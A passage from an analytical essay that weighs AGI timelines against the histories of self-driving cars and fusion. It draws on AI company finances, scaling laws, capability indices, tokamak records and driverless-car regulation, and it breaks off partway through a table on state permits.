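The best figures for AI come from Anthropic, which had to publish its accounts when it applied to list its shares in the autumn of 2026. Its revenue for 2025 was $4.59 billion, according to Mint's *Anthropic made $33 billion in 9 months* (2026). It took in more than that in the first quarter of 2026 and about $11.6 billion in the second, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). Third-quarter revenue was just under $17 billion. The same filing gives a revenue run rate of $81 billion as of October 31, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026).

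A growing company's run rate is higher than the revenue in its accounts. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue comes to about $68 billion a year, compared with a run rate of $81 billion. Growth has also slowed, from about 145% between the first and second quarters to 45% between the second and third.

Whether Anthropic makes a profit depends on which costs count. Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) gives an operating margin of −3% for the third quarter. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO* (2026) gives an adjusted margin of 11% and reports that the company earned $1.70 for each dollar it spent on compute. Anthropic's IPO filing also shows a net loss of $104 billion over nine months, but $94.3 billion of that is an accounting charge. The company had borrowed money through notes that convert into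 shares, and the amount it owed on them rose as the company became more valuable. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) points out that Anthropic has raised $141 billion in all and still has $131 billion. Customers have therefore paid for most of its spending.

OpenAI's finances are less clear. In late September 2026, unnamed sources put its run rate at nearly $70 billion. About a week later, the Financial Times saw investor documents that put it at about $50 billion, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI revenue gap sparks fresh scrutiny of AI valuations* (2026). Someone familiar with the matter told CNBC that the higher figure included gross revenue from partnerships, to make OpenAI easier to compare with Anthropic. NDTV Profit's *GPT 6.2 Reality Check* cites a Guardian report that the run rate was still $50 billion at the end of November, almost 20% below OpenAI's target.

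Much of the money for data centres comes from larger companies. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026 as of their first-quarter results, according to the Financial Times. That total includes ordinary cloud computing and Amazon's warehouses, so it overstates what they plan to spend on AI.

| Figure | Amount | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
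| Anthropic's revenue, January to September 2026 | $33.2 billion | Anthropic, in its filing |
| Anthropic's run rate, end of October 2026 | About $81 billion | Anthropic, in its filing |
| Anthropic's commitments to buy or lease, nearly all for computing | $900.9 billion | Anthropic, in its filing |
| OpenAI's run rate, end of September 2026 | About $50 billion | Documents for investors, seen by the Financial Times |
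| OpenAI's run rate, end of November 2026 | $50 billion | A report in the Guardian |
| Capital spending planned by four large technology companies, 2026 | About $725 billion | The companies' own plans, added up by the Financial Times |

The first step of the loop clearly works for AI. Revenue outran most forecasts, as Todd (2026), who had expected fast progress, notes in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. The second step is less certain. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) observe in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that AI laboratories fund their work largely with investors' money, which depends on investors' expectations rather than current sales.

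Anthropic's sales roughly cover its present costs, but it has promised to buy far more computing power. It owes $70.7 billion in the year to September 2027 alone, several times what private fusion companies had ever raised. If its revenue stayed at $81 billion, that bill would take 87% of it, compared with 59% in the third quarter. It can't easily back out. *'We must pay Google the difference'* (Dina, 2026) reported, when the commitments stood at $518 billion, that Anthropic largely couldn't cancel them. So Anthropic needs its growth to continue. Otherwise, the feedback loop would leave it with a fixed bill to pay out of savings.

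Some of the investors also earn money from AI companies' spending. Broadcom, Google, Nvidia and Microsoft were among the partners due to buy $26 billion of Anthropic's shares privately, and all of them sell chips or computing to AI companies. Their investment is weaker evidence of confidence than the same sum from a pension fund would be, because some of the money comes back to them as sales.

OpenAI's revenue was flat in the autumn, which NDTV Profit attributes mainly to the disappointing launch of a new model, GPT-6.2. After these weak sales, OpenAI cut the size of its funding round and lowered its target valuation to $1.25 trillion, which left less money for the next model.

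### AI that works on AI

Unlike self-driving cars and tokamaks, AI models could help design their successors. They can write code and run experiments, which is a large part of what AI researchers do, so a better model could speed up work on the next one even if nobody bought it.

Anthropic is counting on this, according to Mowshowitz, who reads its prospectus as saying that "closing the loop" is the core business plan and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. OpenAI's spending suggests that it is counting on this too. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's use of coding agents rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 a day by late August. At that rate, the median researcher would use $150,000 worth over 250 working days.

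Anthropic also estimates that the share of its AI research led by Claude under human supervision rose from under 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August, although its own models did the rating. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* (2026) reports that Claude wrote 90% of the contributions to Anthropic's code in September, and that the average engineer contributed 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in its pace of progress.

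These figures are more consistent than they seem. Suppose Claude did its 26% of the research instantly and people did the rest at their old speed. The research would take 74% as long, so it would go 1/0.74, or 1.35, times as fast. To double the pace, AI would have to cut research time by 50%. Writing 45 times as much code doesn't do that if researchers spend most of their time deciding what to try or waiting for experiments to finish.

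Waiting for chips may be the larger problem. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and the rest to final training runs. If the chips are already busy, an agent that proposes ten times as many experiments mostly makes the queue longer. More chips would shorten the queue, and revenue helps pay for them, so the research loop partly depends on the revenue loop.

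### Whether the research loop can sustain itself

Cunningham and colleagues ask when AI progress would keep accelerating without any more people or chips. They start their estimate from two recent trends. Algorithms have been getting about three times as efficient each year, so a given ability takes a third of the computing it took a year earlier. Research effort, which combines staff and computing, has also been tripling each year, so it has taken three times the effort to triple efficiency.

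A tripling of efficiency raises a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about seven points (6.5 × ln 3 ≈ 7.1). For the loop to sustain itself, those seven points must make research about three times as productive, since only then does the next tripling need no extra people or chips. Each point therefore has to add about

1/6.5 ≈ 15%

to research productivity.

To estimate how much a point adds now, Cunningham and colleagues compare two Anthropic models 16 points apart, one from February 2025 and one from 2026. Engineers at Anthropic said in a survey that Claude made them about four times as productive. If those 16 points produced the whole gain, each added 9%, because 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. Seven points would then make research 1.9 times as productive, well short of three times. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers' figure is very likely too high,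 so the real contribution may be lower still.

A loop below the threshold can still affect when AGI arrives. On these figures, each improvement in efficiency, measured in doublings, leads to another about 0.56 times as large. The series 1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … adds up to about 2.3, so extra people and chips would eventually produce about 2.3 times the improvement they would without the loop. If Claude only makes engineers twice as productive, the multiple is about 1.4.

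The threshold depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. Cunningham and colleagues use a 2024 estimate of threefold a year. They also list a 2026 estimate of tenfold, which covers every stage of building a model. With that figure and the same growth in effort, each point would need to add only about 7%, and the engineers' 9% would be enough. So published estimates can support either answer. Two of these researchers wrote in a note for METR (2026) that their numbers were "very loose" and that they couldn't rule out a substantial acceleration.

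Their data also describe the past, and AI's contribution to research seems to be growing. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used by coding agents grew a hundredfold in the first half of 2026. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compared Claude's research decisions with those of human researchers. According to Cunningham and colleagues, models from 2025 made the better choice half the time, and a model from April 2026 did so 64% of the time.

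There is also reason to expect the loop to weaken. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares a research agent to a robot that helps pick apples. The robot may clear the low branches very quickly and still never reach the high ones. Similarly, an agent could make a hundred quick improvements to training code and then find very few more, because the first hundred were the easy ones.

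Progress could also accelerate in what Cunningham and colleagues call narrow abilities but not in broad ones. Models might become excellent at making training cheaper but hardly improve at work that a computer can't check. Laboratories would report very large efficiency gains from this feedback loop, but AGI would not arrive much sooner. But faster AI research might also lead to a better way for models to learn from few examples, which would help with everything else.

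Neither self-driving cars nor fusion power had this loop, so it easily passes condition (b). But that also means neither precedent can test it, and there is no record of how such loops turn out.

### Demand is not nearness

Sceptics object that sales only show that people want today's products. Apple's iPhone sales of about $200 billion a year aren't a sign that phones are about to become a different kind of product, and Mobileye's profits in 2016 weren't a sign that robotaxis would arrive soon.

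If AI stopped improving tomorrow, companies would still pay for coding agents, and OpenAI would still sell the ChatGPT advertisements that reportedly bring in $3 billion a year. We would therefore expect high revenue whether AGI was three years away or thirty. Anthropic estimates that 5% to 7% of its 2026 revenue came from customers who broke its terms of service. According to Mint, these probably include rival laboratories that train their own models on Claude's answers. If so, some of the demand for AI comes from AI developers.

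The size of the market doesn't show much about how close AGI is either. The two companies' combined run rate is about $131 billion, or 0.1% of the world's annual output of $118 trillion. Revenue could be that low even if AI were about to do nearly all cognitive work, because a model that does a $1,000 job for $20 would bring in only a fiftieth of the wages it could replace. Revenue could also be high while AGI is still far away.

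The objection is stronger against treating revenue as a measure of progress than against the loop, which only requires that the money pay for further research. That money could come from any source. Google's search advertising paid for Waymo for years, though no one thought that selling advertisements brought driverless cars closer in any other way.

Waymo's history also suggests that a lack of early revenue did little to delay self-driving cars. Google, one of the richest companies in the world, started the project in 2009, and it still took eleven years to open a driverless service to the public. More revenue from passengers would hardly have shortened that time, because Waymo was short of working technology rather than cash.

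It would have mattered more to Argo, which depended on two carmakers and closed when they stopped funding it. OpenAI had a bad autumn in 2026 but still had more than $130 billion on its balance sheet and customers paying about $4 billion a month.

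## Whether progress follows predictably from compute

Anthropic and OpenAI spend much of their money on compute, which brings AGI closer only if more compute keeps producing more capable models. AI scaling laws support part of this assumption. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to past results, that predicts performance from inputs such as compute, data or, for a tokamak, the size of the machine.

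People sometimes cite scaling laws as if they predicted AGI itself. For that, three things would have to be true:

1. More compute lowers a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts text.
2. A model with a lower loss does better at useful tasks.
3. Doing better at the tasks that researchers test leads to AGI.

There is strong evidence that compute predicts loss, mixed evidence that loss predicts performance on tasks, and weak evidence that task performance predicts AGI.

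### From compute to loss

A language model learns by predicting the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If it gave the right token a probability of *p*, its loss on that token is −ln p, and its overall loss is the average over a large body of text. As training compute *C* grows, the loss falls roughly as

L = E + A·C^(−α).

*E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited compute, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Researchers estimate the constants *A* and α from models they have already trained.

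Suppose, to use made-up numbers, that E = 1.7, A = 1,990 and α = 0.15, with compute counted in single arithmetic operations.

| Training compute (operations) | Loss above *E* | Total loss | Typical probability given to the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 0.50 | 2.20 | 11% |
| 10²⁵ | 0.35 | 2.05 | 13% |
| 10²⁶ | 0.25 | 1.95 | 14% |
| 10²⁷ | 0.18 | 1.88 | 15% |
| Unlimited | 0 | 1.70 | 18% |

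Each tenfold increase in compute removes about 29% of the loss above *E*, so halving that part takes about 100 times as much compute. Under this formula, loss keeps falling as compute grows, but each equal reduction takes more compute than the one before.

Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI made scaling laws famous in 2020, when they found that loss followed a power law over seven orders of magnitude. They advised companies to use most of any extra compute to train bigger models. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind corrected that advice. They trained models of many sizes at each of several fixed amounts of compute, and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. Their 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, beat DeepMind's 280-billion-parameter Gopher with the same compute because they trained it on more than four times as much text.

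So the general form of the law survived, but companies that followed its first version would waste compute. With a good training recipe, the law can be very accurate. OpenAI reported in 2023 that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. Spitzer had no comparable way to predict Model C's performance when he planned it.

### From loss to test scores

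But people pay for models that can do tasks, and a smooth fall in loss can produce a sudden jump in a model's success on a task. Suppose a task has 20 steps and a model must get all of them right. At 80% reliability per step it succeeds 1% of the time, at 90% it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 82% of the time. Someone who had only seen models at 80% or below might conclude that AI couldn't do the task at all. Researchers call such jumps emergence. Scoring each step separately makes some of them disappear, but not all.

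*Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found that performance on 18 of them (39%) improved smoothly as loss fell. On the other 28, performance jumped suddenly, rose and then fell, got steadily worse, or followed no clear trend.

The trend also depended on choices that look harmless. On a question-answering test called CoQA, models trained on one collection of web text seemed to improve faster than models trained on another. When the researchers measured loss on computer code instead of web text, the order reversed. Lourie and colleagues also compared ten tasks that two research groups had both used, and three followed different trends in the two groups' results. One apparent lack of trend arose because the models were too similar in loss for a trend to show.

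This evidence is about current practice and comes from only two projects, mostly with small models. As Lourie and colleagues point out, neural networks were hard to train until people learned how, and forecasting test scores may get easier in the same way.

*Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) describes a neural network that predicts a model's future scores from its past scores and its losses on individual tokens. The paper reports an average error of 2.0 percentage points across 66 tasks, compared with 3.6 for a standard formula. Even the standard formula's error seems small, but a small average error doesn't require a useful trend. If a model guesses on a four-option test and scores 25% at every size, a prediction of 25% will be accurate until a larger model suddenly does better than chance.

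The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes a pattern that may reconcile these results. Models with the same loss tend to have the same abilities, even when nobody could have predicted those abilities. If so, a company that matches its rival's loss can expect to roughly match the rival's products, but neither company knows which abilities will come with the next drop in loss.

### An index of many tests

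Individual tests are erratic, but their errors may partly cancel out in an average. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. It can't simply average the scores, because old models never took the new tests and new models get nearly full marks on the old ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) explains the solution, which is to estimate the ability of every model and the difficulty of every benchmark together. A model with ability *c* should score about

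1/(1 + e^(−s(c − d)))

on a benchmark of difficulty *d*, where *s* is how sharply that benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. With *s* at 0.2, a model whose ability equals the difficulty scores 50%, and a model ten points better scores 88%. Two models that share no benchmark can still go on the same scale if enough other models connect them. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

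Estimated ability has risen roughly in a straight line over time, even though the method uses no information about dates or compute. Epoch AI puts the rise at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024. These models write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. Models without this ability improved by only 6 points a year.

The change of pace shows the limits of extrapolating the trend in a straight line. In September 2024 the best ordinary model scored about 133. A forecaster who extended the old trend would have expected about 143 by June 2026, when Claude Fable 5 scored 162. That miss of about 19 points is as large as the gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Earlier, the record had hardly moved for almost a year, from 126.2 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 for Claude 3 Opus. The trend changed because companies found a new way to use compute,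 and no scaling law had predicted when they would. The surprise favoured the optimists, but the pace of progress could presumably halve as unexpectedly as it doubled.

The index also has an arbitrary scale. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares it to IQ, where going from 115 to 130 isn't the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100. A different but equally reasonable scale could turn the straight line into a curve. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds a speed-up in 2024 in both the index and METR's time horizons, but the forum post says this might come from a flaw that the two measures share. Forecasters can still use the index to predict its own future values, but a straight line on it doesn't mean that AI is progressing towards AGI at a constant rate.

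### How much of the rise comes from compute

A trend over time could continue for reasons unrelated to compute. Denain (2025), in *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, compared models' scores directly with their training compute. He found that scores rose with compute, but newer models beat older ones trained with the same amount. He had to leave out many of the best models, including OpenAI's o1, because their makers don't publish enough to estimate their compute.

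Families of open models allow a cleaner comparison. Meta trained its 2023 Llama 2 models on the same amount of text, so the 70-billion-parameter version took about ten times the compute of the 7-billion one. In Epoch AI's table, the larger model scores 113.6 and the smaller 98.4. Ten times the compute thus added about 15 points, which matches the figure Cunningham and colleagues used for the research loop. The margins of error are wide, and the 34-billion version scored slightly below the 13-billion one. Returns may also shrink as models improve. In a family of small coding models from Alibaba, tripling the size from 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters added 15 points, while more than doubling it from 14 to 32 billion added only 3.

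According to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, a running list of its findings, OpenAI's spending on compute is tripling each year and Anthropic's is quadrupling. At 15 points per tenfold increase, that would add 7 to 9 points a year, or between half and two thirds of the recent gain of 14 points a year. This estimate is rough because much of the money pays for serving customers rather than training, and each dollar buys more computing every year. But it suggests that progress depends on both compute and better methods, and that only compute's contribution follows anything like a law.

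### From test scores to AGI

If the index keeps rising at 14 points a year from Claude Fable 5's 162, it will reach 180 in the autumn of 2027 and 220 in the summer of 2030. Nobody knows whether either score would mean AGI.

The index could also miss an ability altogether. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) introduced a test that uses a complex board game to check whether AI models improve with repeated attempts, and reported that they struggle to. Like the lack of long-term memory, this weakness could prevent a model from doing most jobs even if it did well on all 41 benchmarks. More compute might produce the missing ability as a side effect, as it did with translation and arithmetic, or someone might have to invent a new method. Researchers can't use scaling laws to predict which, because they can fit such laws only to abilities that have already begun to improve.

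### Reinforcement learning and longer thinking

Most scaling laws describe pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Reasoning models also use compute in two other ways. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many problems with answers a computer can check, and training strengthens whatever led to correct ones. After training, the company can use more compute on each question by letting the model write more reasoning. This is called inference compute, and the company pays for it every time someone uses the model. Ord argues in *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* that the rapid growth of training compute has ended, and that companies now get most of their gains by letting models think for longer.

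Ord's *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compares the returns from reinforcement learning and inference compute, using two graphs OpenAI published with o1 that show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition. Multiplying inference compute by 100 raised the score from about 20% to 80%. Multiplying reinforcement learning compute by 100 raised it from about 33% to 66%, about half the gain. Reinforcement learning would therefore need 10,000 times the compute to match the gain from 100 times more inference. Later models fit the same pattern. OpenAI's o3 had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, which helped about as much as letting o1 write three times as many tokens.

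Scaling up reinforcement learning was cheap at first because companies used so little of it. If it adds 1% to the cost of pretraining, using ten times as much raises the total cost by only 9%. But once reinforcement learning costs as much as pretraining, as a chart from xAI suggested it did for Grok 4 in July 2025, the next tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord estimates that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a million times as much reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, that would require a million data centres like its existing one, which has 200,000 chips, and five years of the world's electricity. In November 2025, he expected another jump or two in reasoning before cheap gains ran out.

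Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this but disputes how long the extra costs last. The price of any given level of ability has been falling very roughly fivefold to tenfold a year. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed 43 million tokens to score about 27% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems. By December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million, at about a third of the cost. If a job costs $50,000 with the first AI model that can do it, a tenfold fall each year would bring the price to $500 in two years.

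Epoch AI also doubts the figure of 10,000. The original graphs have few points, OpenAI removed the numbers from their axes, and better training methods can change the slope. In one comparison, at much smaller scale, a newer method of reinforcement learning improved more than twice as fast as a standard one. Companies also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a tiny part of the total cost. But Epoch AI admits that small, cheap models are often more brittle than their test scores suggest, so real costs may be falling more slowly than they appear to be.

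Scores since then favour Epoch AI, though not decisively. The top score on the index rose from 150.3 in October 2025 to 162.5 in June 2026, faster than 14 points a year, but Ord's "jump or two" could account for that. The dispute matters more if AGI has to do the work cheaply, as Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require, than if it only has to be able to do the work.

### The fusion trend that stalled

Someone in the early 1990s could have made an equally good case that fusion was on a predictable path. Wurzel and Hsu's list of the best triple products achieved by tokamaks runs from 2.0 × 10¹⁶ keV·s/m³ in the Soviet T-3 in 1969 to 7.9 × 10²⁰ in Princeton's TFTR in February 1995. The record rose about 40,000-fold in those 26 years. It doubled every 20 months on average, somewhat faster than the two years usually given for Moore's law, the growth in the number of transistors on a chip.

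The average hides a steady slowdown, which appears when we work out the doubling time between records.

| Year | Machine | Triple product (keV·s/m³) | Doubling time since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1969 | T-3, Soviet Union | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | |
| 1978 | Alcator A, United States | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 11 months |
| 1984 | Alcator C, United States | 1.2 × 10²⁰ | 2.6 years |
| 1991 | JET, Britain | 6.1 × 10²⁰ | about 3 years |
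| 1995 | TFTR, United States | 7.9 × 10²⁰ | almost 9 years |

A plasma keeps itself hot at a triple product (density × temperature × confinement time) of around 3 × 10²¹ keV·s/m³. In 1978 that was 125 times the record, or about seven doublings. At 11 months per doubling, a forecaster would have expected a tokamak to reach this threshold by 1985. In 1995 the remaining factor was less than four, which at the average pace should have taken until 1998 to close. No tokamak has beaten TFTR's record since. JET's best-documented recent shots, in 2021 and 2023, reached 2.2 and 1.4 × 10²⁰, although they were meant to test ways of running ITER, not to set records.

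The triple-product record also exaggerated how close fusion was. TFTR set it by heating its fuel to 43 keV, far above the range in which the single threshold applies, and the gain in that shot was only 0.16. An earlier TFTR shot with a lower triple product had a gain of 0.28. In 1997 JET reached a gain of 0.63, still the best for any tokamak, without setting a triple-product record. AI companies face a similar temptation to pursue a high score on a benchmark that everybody watches.

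The trend stopped because further progress depended largely on building bigger tokamaks. A magnetic field can hold a plasma only at a small fraction of the field's own pressure, which grows with the square of the field's strength. Since plasma pressure is density times temperature, the field limits the product of those two. The third quantity, confinement time, depends largely on size, because heat takes longer to leak out of a bigger machine. In a scaling law that physicists fitted in the late 1990s to results from tokamaks around the world, confinement time grows almost with the square of the machine's radius if nothing else changes. Doubling the radius multiplies confinement time by about four, but it also multiplies the volume by eight and raises the cost steeply.

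By the 1990s the magnets were near their limits, so the next big improvement needed a much bigger machine, ITER, with about twice JET's radius and a price of more than €20 billion. Physicists project that ITER will reach a confinement time of 3.7 seconds, compared with 0.28 in TFTR's record shot, and a triple product of 7.4 × 10²¹. Wurzel and Hsu now expect that result in 2039.

As far as anyone knows, the tokamak scaling law correctly predicted how a machine of a given size and magnetic field would perform. Fusion forecasts failed because governments took decades to build the machine. Similarly, a forecast based on an accurate AI scaling law can still get the date of AGI wrong if companies can't get the compute.

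Fusion researchers have found two ways around the bottleneck. SPARC's new magnets produce a field more than twice as strong as ITER's. The product of its projected density, temperature and confinement time is 6.2 × 10²¹, close to ITER's figure, though the machine is less than a third as wide. NIF improved without a bigger laser. It got 14 kilojoules of fusion energy from 1.8 megajoules of laser light in 2013, and 8.6 megajoules from 2.1 in 2025. The yield rose abruptly from around 50 kilojoules in 2019 to more than a megajoule in 2021, when the fuel began to heat itself strongly enough to spread the reaction, and a smooth curve through the earlier shots would not have predicted that jump.

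### What could be AI's ITER

Under condition (b), fusion once had this advantage too, because its progress followed its inputs closely for a quarter of a century. Compute can make AGI more predictable than fusion only if the supply of compute keeps growing until AGI arrives. A shortage of chips, electricity, data or money could stop that growth.

Epoch AI found in October 2026 that the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter had grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. The growth was faster in 2023. AI laboratories can increase their compute faster than the supply grows for a while by taking a larger share, since OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025. If their share is 25% and their compute triples each year while the total grows 2.5-fold, they would be using all of the world's AI compute in under eight years.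 If their compute quadruples each year, it would take about three. Other customers will still need chips, so the limit would be felt sooner. In May 2026 Epoch AI warned that demand for tokens seemed to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them.

Electricity limits how long the biggest data centres can keep growing. Since August 2024, the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months. If the largest site draws one gigawatt and chips do twice as much work per watt every two years, then after six more years at this pace the largest site would have about 1,250 times as much computing power and draw about 156 gigawatts, a third of average US electricity use. So this trend will almost certainly slow by the early 2030s, though companies can link several sites to train one model.

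Under Hoffmann's rule, 100 times as much compute calls for ten times as much text. Pablo Villalobos and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that models would use up the stock of public human writing between 2026 and 2032. Running out needn't stop progress, because companies can train on text that models generate, and reinforcement learning uses problems rather than prose. But scaling laws fitted to human text may stop applying.

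Cost has grown fastest. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If its spending kept quadrupling every year from an annual rate of $40 billion, it would pass $2.5 trillion in three years, more than three times the total that the four largest technology companies planned to invest in 2026. Revenue would have to grow at a similar pace to pay for it.

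Epoch AI's *Impact report 2025* describes a study of whether compute, power and data could keep growing at recent rates until 2030. The study concluded that each bottleneck could probably be overcome. Google DeepMind, an interested party, commissioned it. The estimates above are compatible with that conclusion, but they give little support for the same growth in the ten years after 2030.

If compute does run short, AI progress would probably slow down rather than stop for thirty years. Fusion's next step was a single machine that nobody could buy in parts, whereas a laboratory that can't afford ten times as many chips can buy 20% more and use them immediately. But a slowdown could still delay AGI substantially. If compute triples each year, the next tenfold increase takes about two years, but at 30% growth a year, that increase takes nearly nine. An AGI date that depends on two more tenfold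 increases would move from about 2031 to the mid-2040s, unless better methods made up the difference.

### Why cars couldn't use bigger models

Self-driving companies faced a limit on compute from the start. They could train a model with as much compute as they liked, but the finished model had to run inside a car. A bigger model drains more of the battery and takes longer to respond, because a computer normally has to read all of a model's parameters from memory to produce each output. If the car's memory delivers 200 gigabytes a second, a model with 70 billion parameters, at one byte each, takes about a third of a second to read once. At 65 miles an hour, the car travels ten metres in that time. At that memory speed, a planner that reconsiders ten times a second could read at most 20 gigabytes for each decision.

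Running the model in a data centre wouldn't solve this, because the car couldn't drive itself whenever it lost its signal. Better onboard computers have to be bought for every car, and an extra $5,000 per car adds up to $5 billion for a million cars. Each computer also sits idle while its car is parked, whereas a chip in a data centre can be used for one customer after another.

People disagree about how much this explains. Those who think self-driving is a poor precedent say that the systems of 2016 used hand-written rules, which don't improve with more compute as today's methods do. In their view, the 2016 forecasts failed because the companies hadn't yet found the right method, and AI laboratories now have it in the transformer.

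Sceptics can reply that self-driving developers in 2016 also believed they had found the right method, in deep learning and fleet data. If AGI turns out to need something other than transformers, people will say that today's laboratories didn't use the methods that scale.

### Waymo's scaling study

Waymo's researchers have since tested whether driving has its own scaling laws. In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers, who covered 5.6 million miles. The models take five seconds of traffic and predict how eight cars, cyclists or pedestrians will move over the next eleven seconds. They treat each small movement as a token, so the loss is calculated as it is for text.

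They trained 84 models, with 900,000 to 118 million parameters, on seven compute budgets that spanned a little over two orders of magnitude. For each budget, they plotted loss against model size and chose the size with the lowest loss. That loss fell as a power of compute, as it does for language models. The best number of parameters grew as C^0.63 (±0.08) and the best number of training examples as C^0.44 (±0.06), where C is compute. With ten times the compute, the best model is therefore about 4.3 times as large and trained on 2.8 times as many examples.

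For the same compute, the best driving models were also about 50 times smaller than the best language models. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that driving takes less stored knowledge than language, and that most driving data shows routine events such as going straight, so a model needs a lot of data to learn the rare events. Small models respond quickly, so Waymo could put the benefits of more training straight into its cars. This weakens the argument that onboard computers held self-driving back, at least for planning. The study provides less evidence about perception, because a separate system gave the models the positions of nearby road users, instead of the models working from camera images.

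A lower loss doesn't guarantee better driving, since a model can predict the next movement well and still drive badly once its own errors affect what happens next. So the researchers had their models control a simulated car for 30 seconds at a time. They counted a run as a failure if the car collided with something or covered a much longer or shorter distance than the human driver had. Failures fell steadily as compute increased.

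Driving has both of the links that support scaling in language models: compute lowers the loss, and a lower loss improves performance on the task. "Progress follows compute" therefore doesn't separate AGI from self-driving today. The remaining difference is that carmakers in 2016 were extrapolating without such a law, while AI laboratories have been measuring theirs since 2020. Under condition (b), that is a real advantage, but only for the first two links. Even with perfect scaling laws, carmakers could still have missed their dates, because they couldn't have learned from those laws how many failures would be tolerable in a driverless service or how much compute it would take to reach that level.

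If failures fall as C^(−b), where C is compute, then cutting them tenfold, which adds one nine of reliability, takes 10^(1/b) times as much compute. That is 100 times as much if *b* is 0.5 and 100,000 times if *b* is 0.2. The formula fits Waymo's results better with a constant added for failures that more compute would never remove. Baniodeh and colleagues think the constant may come from limited data, overlapping examples and simplified inputs, in which case better data would lower it. They also warn that their compute budgets cover too narrow a range to establish that failures follow a power law.

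## Regulation as a gate to deployment

More training may make a car good enough to drive itself, but its maker may still need permission to put it on the road. A regulatory gate is an approval required before anyone may build, test or sell a technology. Defenders of early AGI dates often say that carmakers and reactor builders face such gates, while AI developers do not. This difference helps their case only if gates were an important cause of the delays in self-driving cars and fusion power.

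### What self-driving companies had to ask for

American carmakers don't submit new cars for federal approval. Under a 1966 law, each company certifies that its cars meet the federal safety standards, and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can order a recall if it later finds a defect. In 2016 those standards covered parts such as brakes, mirrors and airbags but not driving software. The Department of Transportation's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* confirmed that September that no federal law stopped a company from selling a self-driving car, provided the car had a conventional design and met the existing standards.

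A car without a steering wheel or pedals couldn't meet US federal safety standards, because several of them assumed a human driver. Its maker needed an exemption, which covered at most 2,500 cars a year. General Motors applied for one in January 2018, for a taxi it planned to launch in 2019, and withdrew the application in 2020 without getting a decision. But its subsidiary Cruise could have started with cars that had steering wheels, as Waymo did. Cruise postponed the 2019 launch because it wanted more testing. The cap was not much of a limit either, since Waymo's whole fleet only reached about 2,500 cars in late 2025.

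States decide which self-driving cars may use their roads, and California was stricter than Arizona. In California, a company needs permits from the Department of Motor Vehicles to test and deploy its cars, and more permits from the Public Utilities Commission to carry passengers and charge fares. Until April 2018, the state had no permit for a test car with nobody at the wheel. Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, told state agencies in 2015 to help companies test. In December 2016, Uber refused to apply for a California permit, and the state revoked the registrations of its 16 test cars. Uber then trucked the cars to Arizona.

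Some officials thought this kind of openness would bring the technology sooner. Pittsburgh's mayor, Bill Peduto, said in 2016 that a city could offer companies like Uber either red tape or a red carpet. In September 2017, the federal government issued new guidance assuring companies that they didn't have to wait before testing or deploying. But Volvo's chief executive, Håkan Samuelsson, had warned in October 2015 that the United States could lose its lead because each state was writing its own rules.

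The officials wanted investment and Samuelsson wanted simpler rules, so their statements are weak evidence of what careful forecasters believed. But a forecaster in 2016 could truthfully have said that no single regulator could delay self-driving cars, because a company shut out of one state could go to another. The dates slipped anyway, so this supposed advantage of AGI fails condition (b) for self-driving.

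### How much delay regulators caused

If permits had been the main obstacle, driverless taxis should have appeared soon after each state allowed them.

| State | When the law clearly allowed cars with nobody at the wheel | First driverless taxis for the public | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | September 2017, no permit needed | Austin, December 2022 (Cruise) | 5 years |
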